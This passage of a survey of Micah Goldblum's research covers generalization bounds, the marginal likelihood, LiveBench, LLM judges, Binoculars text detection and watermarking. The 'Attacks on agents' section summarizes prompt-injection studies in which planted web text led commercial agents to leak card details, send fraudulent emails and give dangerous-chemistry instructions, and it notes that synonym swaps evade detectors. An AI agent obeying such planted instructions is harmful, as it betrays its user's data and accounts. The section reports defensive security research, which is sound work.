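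Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, including Goldblum as fifth of six authors, compressed networks much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They wrote the network's $D$ parameters as $\theta=\theta_0+Pw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a random matrix fixed in advance, and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only $w$. They then rounded each number in $w$ to one of a few learned values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. Harder tasks need a longer $w$, so the compressed size grows with the difficulty of the task.

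| Dataset | Error from guessing | Best earlier bound | 2022 bound | 2022 bound, prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% | 49.1% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 90.0% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The results in the last column look far better but explain less. Part of the training data was used to choose the prior, and only the rest was used for the bound. Lotfi and colleagues showed that the prior alone, tested on the remaining data, did about as well as earlier bounds of this type. Such a bound is close to an ordinary check on held-back images, which shows that a model generalizes but not why.

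The other bounds help explain why networks generalize, because they moved in the same direction as real accuracy. They worsened when the researchers shuffled the pixels of each image and improved when the network started from one already trained on other images. But calling the bounds "so tight" is generous, since a standard network gets about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, and a guarantee of at most 58.2% leaves most of that success unexplained.

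The group addressed further problems with language models in two 2024 papers. The standard proof needs a loss with an upper limit, but the usual loss for text has none, because a model can give the correct next word a probability near zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and four colleagues, including Goldblum, obtained a limit by smoothing the model's predictions. They produced the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models and found that larger models compressed better. However, the bounds became vacuous at around a billion parameters, and the models were compressed so severely that they wrote poor text.

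*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, with Goldblum as fourth of six authors, removed much of this difficulty by counting individual tokens as examples instead of whole documents. The earlier bound counted documents because the words within a document depend on one another. The new one handles that dependence with martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences in which each step depends on the previous ones. Counting tokens makes $n$ vastly larger, so the model needs much less compression. The bounds extend to LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that people used in practice. They apply to how well a model predicts the next token, and don't guarantee that it tells the truth or reasons correctly.

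Goldblum and his co-authors have themselves raised the most serious objection to compression bounds as an explanation of generalization. In the extended version of their ICML award-winning paper, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues point out that the steps that improve these bounds usually make the network worse. Compression hurts accuracy, while adding parameters usually improves it but loosens the bound. A good bound shows that a simple solution exists and works, but not that the uncompressed network works for the same reason, and it is a poor guide to building a better network.

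### The marginal likelihood

The award paper is mainly about a different way to measure simplicity. The marginal likelihood is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over its parameters before training:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M})=\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w,\mathcal{M})\,p(w\mid\mathcal{M})\,dw.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $\mathcal{M}$ the model, and $p(w\mid\mathcal{M})$ the prior over its parameters $w$. Researchers have long used this quantity to choose between models, because it automatically penalizes needless flexibility. Suppose the data lie on a straight line. A model that can represent only straight lines spreads its probability over few possible datasets, while a polynomial with 100 terms spreads it over many more. Both can fit the data, but the straight-line model gives them a much higher probability.

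Lotfi and colleagues accept this reasoning for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival theories of Mercury's orbit. Their objection is to using it to predict which model will work best after training. The marginal likelihood is also a product of predictions, each made after seeing only the earlier data points:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(\mathcal{D}_i\mid\mathcal{D}_{<i},\mathcal{M}).$$

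The first few predictions count as much as the last few. A model that starts out vague but learns quickly gets a large penalty for its early mistakes, even though people will only use it after it has learned.

They illustrated this by fitting two models to 100 noisy points from a curve made of nine frequencies. One model could use all nine frequencies, and the other only three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better and, after about 50 points, predicted new points better. Yet the log marginal likelihood was still higher for the three-frequency model, at 53.8 against 28.9, and would have stayed higher until there were 297 points. Giving the larger model a more suitable prior removed the problem, so the original prior was partly responsible.

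They proposed the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms and scores a model only on how well it predicts the later points given the earlier ones. Given the first 85 points, the nine-frequency model scored 28.9 and the other model scored 11.45.

The researchers also compared 25 image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a tight prior, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With loose priors the relationship reversed, even though the prior barely affected accuracy. The conditional version tracked accuracy throughout, except for some large, overconfident networks. The reversal is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself than it looks, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, and the approximation used here describes only one region of good parameters and is very sensitive to the number of parameters. Tuning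 the prior separately for each layer also restored the positive relationship.

The remedy has precedents, including *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, in which Fong and Holmes showed that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation (testing on held-back data) averaged over every possible size of held-back set. Dropping the early terms removes the cases with very little training data, which brings the measure closer to an ordinary validation test. Validation loss also tracked accuracy in these experiments when the researchers averaged predictions over many plausible parameter values. The conditional version is most useful for tuning thousands of settings at once by gradient descent, where it beat the marginal likelihood on small datasets.

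The main published critic, Andreas Kirsch of Oxford, argued in *Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) that the conditional version can fail in the same way as the original. It still averages over part of the learning curve, so when data are scarce it can favor a model that learns quickly at first but ends up worse. His example, a simple regression task, proves that this can happen but not that it is common. His later ICLR post, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, also questions Lotfi and colleagues' assumptions and how well the conditional version works in deep learning. Lotfi and colleagues had called it only a "partial remedy", and they say that it doesn't prevent overfitting when people optimize it directly. Their extended version, from May 2023, adds experiments on approximation methods and on choosing between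 networks.

### Training without noise

Any preference networks have for simple solutions could come from their design or their training. SGD's small random batches make its steps noisy, and many researchers credited this noise with leading networks to solutions that generalize.

*Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), by Geiping, Goldblum and three colleagues, tested whether networks need the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to generalize. They removed the noise by training networks on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set at every step. With suitable settings and an explicit penalty in place of the noise, the networks matched ones trained with SGD. A 2023 follow-up, *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, with Goldblum as sixth of seven authors, did not use gradients. One of its methods drew random parameters until some fitted the training examples. This is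 feasible only for very small training sets, on which the resulting networks did about as well as those trained with SGD.

Given these results, the preference more likely comes from the design of the network. Goldblum and colleagues propose that solutions that generalize occupy a larger volume of the space of possible parameters, so almost any search method tends to find them. Small batches are still useful for a separate reason, their efficiency in training language models.

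### Networks that run longer

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores its running time. A short program for solving mazes may need many steps on a large maze, but a standard network does a fixed amount of computation on each input. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this limit prevents transformers, the design behind current language models, from running many simple algorithms that would generalize well.

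Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, including Goldblum, had tried a way around this limit in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). Their recurrent networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for longer without new parameters. The researchers trained them on easy mazes, chess puzzles and sums over strings of bits, then tested them on harder versions, where accuracy rose as the networks ran for more steps.

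But the answers deteriorated if the networks ran for too long. In *End-to-End Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, again including Goldblum, called this "overthinking". To prevent it, they fed the original problem back in at every step so that it stayed available, and they trained the network to make progress from partly finished work, whatever the step number. Networks trained on 32-bit strings could then handle 512-bit strings. Success on these tasks, which have known, exact algorithms, doesn't establish that the method extends to open-ended reasoning.

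In 2025 Geiping, Goldstein and others, without Goldblum, applied the idea to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model did better on reasoning tests when it repeated its central block more times. Most commercial models instead get extra computation by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

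## Testing and securing language models, and his public views

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Researchers can hold back some photographs from a classifier's training and test it on those, but language models train on much of the public web, where most published tests also appear. When a model's training data includes a test's questions, the problem is called test contamination. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers, so its score is a poor measure of how it handles new questions.

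There is good evidence that this happens. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that models did much worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, if the problems were published after the models' training data ended. On older problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### LiveBench

LiveBench is a language-model test designed to limit contamination and avoid subjective grading. Goldblum is the last of its 18 authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2025. The AI company Abacus.AI sponsored the work, and all four equal first authors list the company as their affiliation.

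The 2024 version had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, grouped into mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Some tasks use recent material. In one, the model must correct typos that a program inserted into the abstract of a new research paper, without changing anything else. In another, it must reorder the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary. Other tasks are harder versions of old tests, such as logic puzzles about which person in a line has which hobby.

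Every question has an answer that a program can check. This rules out a lot of ordinary work, such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii, an example White and colleagues give. In the instruction-following tasks, a model might have to summarize a *Guardian* article within a word limit. The program checks only whether the model obeyed the limit and any other rules, so a dull or inaccurate summary can get full marks.

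To limit contamination, the researchers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks. They hold back each new batch for a month before publishing it. This protects the test only partly, because about five-sixths of the questions are public at any time and a newly trained model could have seen them. Some mathematics questions are also reworded contest problems that were already online. The researchers seem to have recognized these limits, because they changed "contamination-free" in the paper's original title to "contamination-limited".

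The top models scored below 65% according to the original abstract, and below 70% according to the later version. In the later version, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 64.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.5%. The leader varied by category, with Claude first in coding, a Gemini model in instruction following, and the small o1-mini in reasoning. Dracarys2, an Abacus.AI model, came about 14th of 40 overall but third in coding. Abacus.AI had a conflict of interest as both sponsor and entrant, though fixed answers and public code leave little room for favoritism.

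White and colleagues report that the rankings barely changed over the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997. This is weaker evidence of a stable test than it looks, because most of the questions stayed the same each time. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000.

Those scores and that version of the test are now out of date. In *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal (2026) describes LiveBench 2.0, which Abacus.AI runs. Five of its seven parts test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. These parts cover long agentic work, coding, browser use, research and design. The other two are shorter sets on reasoning and data analysis. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Neon led with 87.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for second at 84.9%. The best model with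 downloadable weights, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 70.3%.

The rise from 64.7% to 87.4% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks are different. Small leads don't last long either. Less than a month earlier, Jumali (2026) had reported in *15 Model AI Terbaik 2026 Versi LiveBench, Claude Memimpin* that Claude models held the top three places. LiveBench 2.0 also reports the cost per successful task, which changes the order again: $1.94 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $2.65 for Neon and $9.85 for Fable. Design is an awkward addition to a test built on fixed answers, since a design task rarely has only one good solution.

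### Judges that prefer style

When a question has no fixed answer, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Judges are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes and tend to favor long answers and answers they wrote themselves. White and colleagues found that two GPT-4 models did noticeably better on Arena-Hard, a test with GPT-4 as the judge, than on LiveBench. In tests on logic puzzles and contest problems, they also found that a model that struggles with a hard question struggles to grade answers to it, though they don't consider the result definitive.

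Benjamin Feuer, Goldblum and six colleagues examined LLM judges more closely in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025). They questioned a common claim by developers of new preference optimization methods, who often cited favorable verdicts from an LLM judge as evidence that their models were better aligned with human wishes. Preference optimization is part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers, with one marked as better.

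To check this, the researchers assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They found that judges' preferences did not correlate with these concrete measures. The judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, so a developer who trains a model to score well with a judge may get a more polished model that is no safer or more truthful. Supervised fine-tuning affected the concrete measures more than preference optimization did, and using more data and more varied prompts helped most.

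This seems to conflict with LiveBench, whose scores had a 0.88 correlation with Arena-Hard's. The likely explanation is that LiveBench compared 40 models ranging from very weak to very strong, which almost any sensible test would rank in a similar order. A judge is much less informative about models of similar ability that differ mainly in their post-training, and those are the models developers most want to use a judge to compare.

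Models used as judges may be more reliable when the question is narrow. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), Kevin David Hayes, Goldblum and four colleagues listed 27 specific ways image generators fail to follow a prompt, such as drawing the wrong number of objects. They then tested the judges themselves, checking whether models that read images could spot each failure in pictures from five generators.

A related problem is whether a model can tell when its own answer is wrong. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Sanyam Kapoor and nine colleagues, including Goldblum as second-to-last author, argued that asking a model for its confidence isn't enough. They fine-tuned models on answers marked right or wrong and outperformed the standard methods with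 only a thousand examples. Many of these models could also estimate the reliability of other models' answers.

### Detecting machine-written text

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), with Abhimanyu Hans as first author and Goldblum as sixth of eight, describes a way to detect machine-written text without training a detector on examples of it. The method starts from the idea that language models tend to choose likely words, so a second language model should assign high probabilities to the words in their writing. A detector can measure this by averaging $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the second model gave each token, given the tokens before it.

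Surprise alone is a poor guide, because it also depends on the subject. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the result will contain unlikely words even though a machine wrote it, and the detector can't see the request that explains them. Binoculars corrects for this with a second, closely related model:

$$B(x)=\frac{-\sum_i \log p_1(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_i\sum_{v} p_1(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log p_2(v\mid x_{<i})}.$$

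Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. The numerator is the total surprise of the actual text under the first model. The denominator is the surprise of the first model's predictions under the second model at the same points, which gives a baseline for the surprise expected of machine-written text in that context. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the actual tokens average 4 bits of surprise and the baseline is 5 bits, the score is 0.8 and the text looks machine-written. With a baseline of 3.5 bits, the score is about 1.14 and the text looks human-written.

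Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of samples from ChatGPT and other models with a false positive rate of 0.01%. In a school, the false positive rate matters more than the detection rate. Among 10,000 essays written by students and 1,000 written by ChatGPT, such a detector would catch about 900 of the ChatGPT essays and wrongly flag about one student's. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag a hundred. Binoculars is known to misclassify famous text. It labels the US Constitution as machine-written because language models have memorized it and therefore predict its wording well.

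Later testing supported the method but showed it is easy to evade. *RAID* (2024), by Liam Dugan and colleagues, compared 12 detectors on more than six million generated texts. Binoculars was among the strongest, but simple changes such as swapping in synonyms made it much less effective. The 90% figure was measured on text from chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, and there is little reason to assume it holds for current ones.

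Watermarking is an alternative when the developer cooperates. The model slightly favors certain words in a hidden pattern that a detector can later look for. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), John Kirchenbauer and nine colleagues, including Goldblum, found that a watermark could still be detected after people rewrote the text, though the detector then needed about 800 tokens on average.

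### Attacks on agents

An attacker who tricks an AI agent can make it take harmful actions, as well as produce bad text like a tricked chatbot. An agent may browse the web, read email, remember earlier sessions and use its owner's accounts. It reads a lot of text by strangers, and language models don't reliably distinguish information in that text from instructions they should follow. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in text the agent will read, without access to the model, its training data or its user.

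In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025), Ang Li, Yin Zhou and colleagues, with Goldblum as last author, attacked commercial agents that operate a web browser or computer, and an open-source agent for chemistry research. The attacks required no knowledge of machine learning. They got the web agents to give away private data such as credit card details, download files from untrusted sources and send fraudulent emails from the user's account. They got the chemistry agent to provide instructions for making a dangerous substance. The tests showed that these harms were possible, but not how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use.

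Larger tests suggest that the weakness is general. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a 2025 public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded, and an attacker can keep trying. More capable models were not much more resistant. Defenses have improved since then. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a persistent simulated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against its newest browser agent, but said this was still a meaningful risk.

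*Hidden No More*, the paper on recovering users' prompts, also proposes a defense called Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several computers so that none holds enough to reconstruct the whole. The researchers found that it withstood their own attack and earlier ones without becoming impractically slow. The protection depends on the computers not pooling what they hold.

### What Goldblum has said in public

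Goldblum's most direct public comments on where AI should go come from his October 2025 lecture at Columbia. After describing networks that run longer on harder problems, he said that thinking longer about harder problems is only one strength of human thinking. People can also learn different strategies for different kinds of problems, then combine them on a problem they have never seen. He suggested that researchers might "take inspiration from all the amazing features of human cognition", as Young quotes him, and build models with the same abilities. He did not predict when models might have them.

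His choice of workshops gives some idea of what he considers important. Goldblum's CV lists five that he chaired or helped organize:

| Year and conference | Subject | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, NeurIPS | Dataset curation and security | Chair |
| 2023, NeurIPS | Backdoors in deep learning | Organizer |
| 2024, NeurIPS | Red teaming (attacking systems to find their weaknesses) for generative AI | Organizer |
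| 2024, NeurIPS | Scientific methods for understanding neural networks | Organizer |
| 2025, ICLR | Trust in language models and their applications | Chair |

Four of the five are about security or trust, which fits the "AI safety" he lists as a research area. His published work on safety has mostly studied specific, measurable failures, such as poisoned data, leaked prompts and agents that follow strangers' instructions. The 2025 workshop was subtitled "From Guardrails to Explainability to Regulation", but organizing a discussion of regulation doesn't mean he supports any particular law.

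Most of the press coverage listed on his CV is about particular results, including LiveBench, Binoculars, LowKey and image generators that copy their training images. The broader pieces are a 2024 *Nature* feature on how close AI is to human-level intelligence and a 2023 *Daily Maverick* article on AI and the future of work.

Goldblum and his 17 co-authors signed a short ethics statement in the LiveBench paper. They saw no inherently negative effects on society from the benchmark, and hoped it would speed up research and make evaluation more rigorous. Some people who worry about the pace of AI would see faster research as a drawback, but the co-authors didn't discuss this in the statement.

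LeCun has often dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity, but having worked with him is not evidence that Goldblum shares that view.

### The Perspectives survey

Goldblum has also collected other researchers' opinions. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) presents their answers to six questions, on subjects including neglected problems, interpretability, benchmarks and the future of academic research. Goldblum is the first of its four editors, with Anima Anandkumar, Richard Baraniuk and Tom Goldstein.

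The editors wrote that they planned to repeat the survey until a "paperclip-frenzy-driven doomsday", a joking reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. The joke doesn't show whether the editors take such risks seriously.

Two of the answers bear on how to test AI. Kyunghyun Cho said that the field concentrates too much on problems whose answers are easy to check, because easy checking speeds up progress. LiveBench, which came out the following year, is limited in this way so that its scores are objective. Melanie Mitchell criticized fixed tests that report only an average score, and warned that exams written for people rest on assumptions that don't hold for machines. She also said that no AI system came close to people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests abstract reasoning. That was true in 2023, but OpenAI's o3 scored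 about 76% on ARC a year later.

The contributors disagreed about whether anyone understands deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson said the real problem was a failure to acknowledge progress. He cited non-vacuous generalization bounds and the limited role of random batches, both of which Goldblum has studied with Wilson or Goldstein. Preetum Nakkiran agreed there had been progress, but thought it was less formal and less useful for prediction than many had hoped. Zachary Lipton was more pessimistic, and said theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014. Max Welling was willing to use systems that nobody fully understands if they could be certified for a particular job, just as he boards airplanes without knowing how their software works.

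Wilson also made the survey's most skeptical remark about artificial general intelligence. He said people worry about it, but researchers had not taken even the most basic steps toward a system that could propose a theory like general relativity. His broader claim that AI systems had not "scratched the surface of scientific discovery" is out of date, because they have since produced new results in mathematics. Proving a theorem is different, though, from proposing a new theory of physics.
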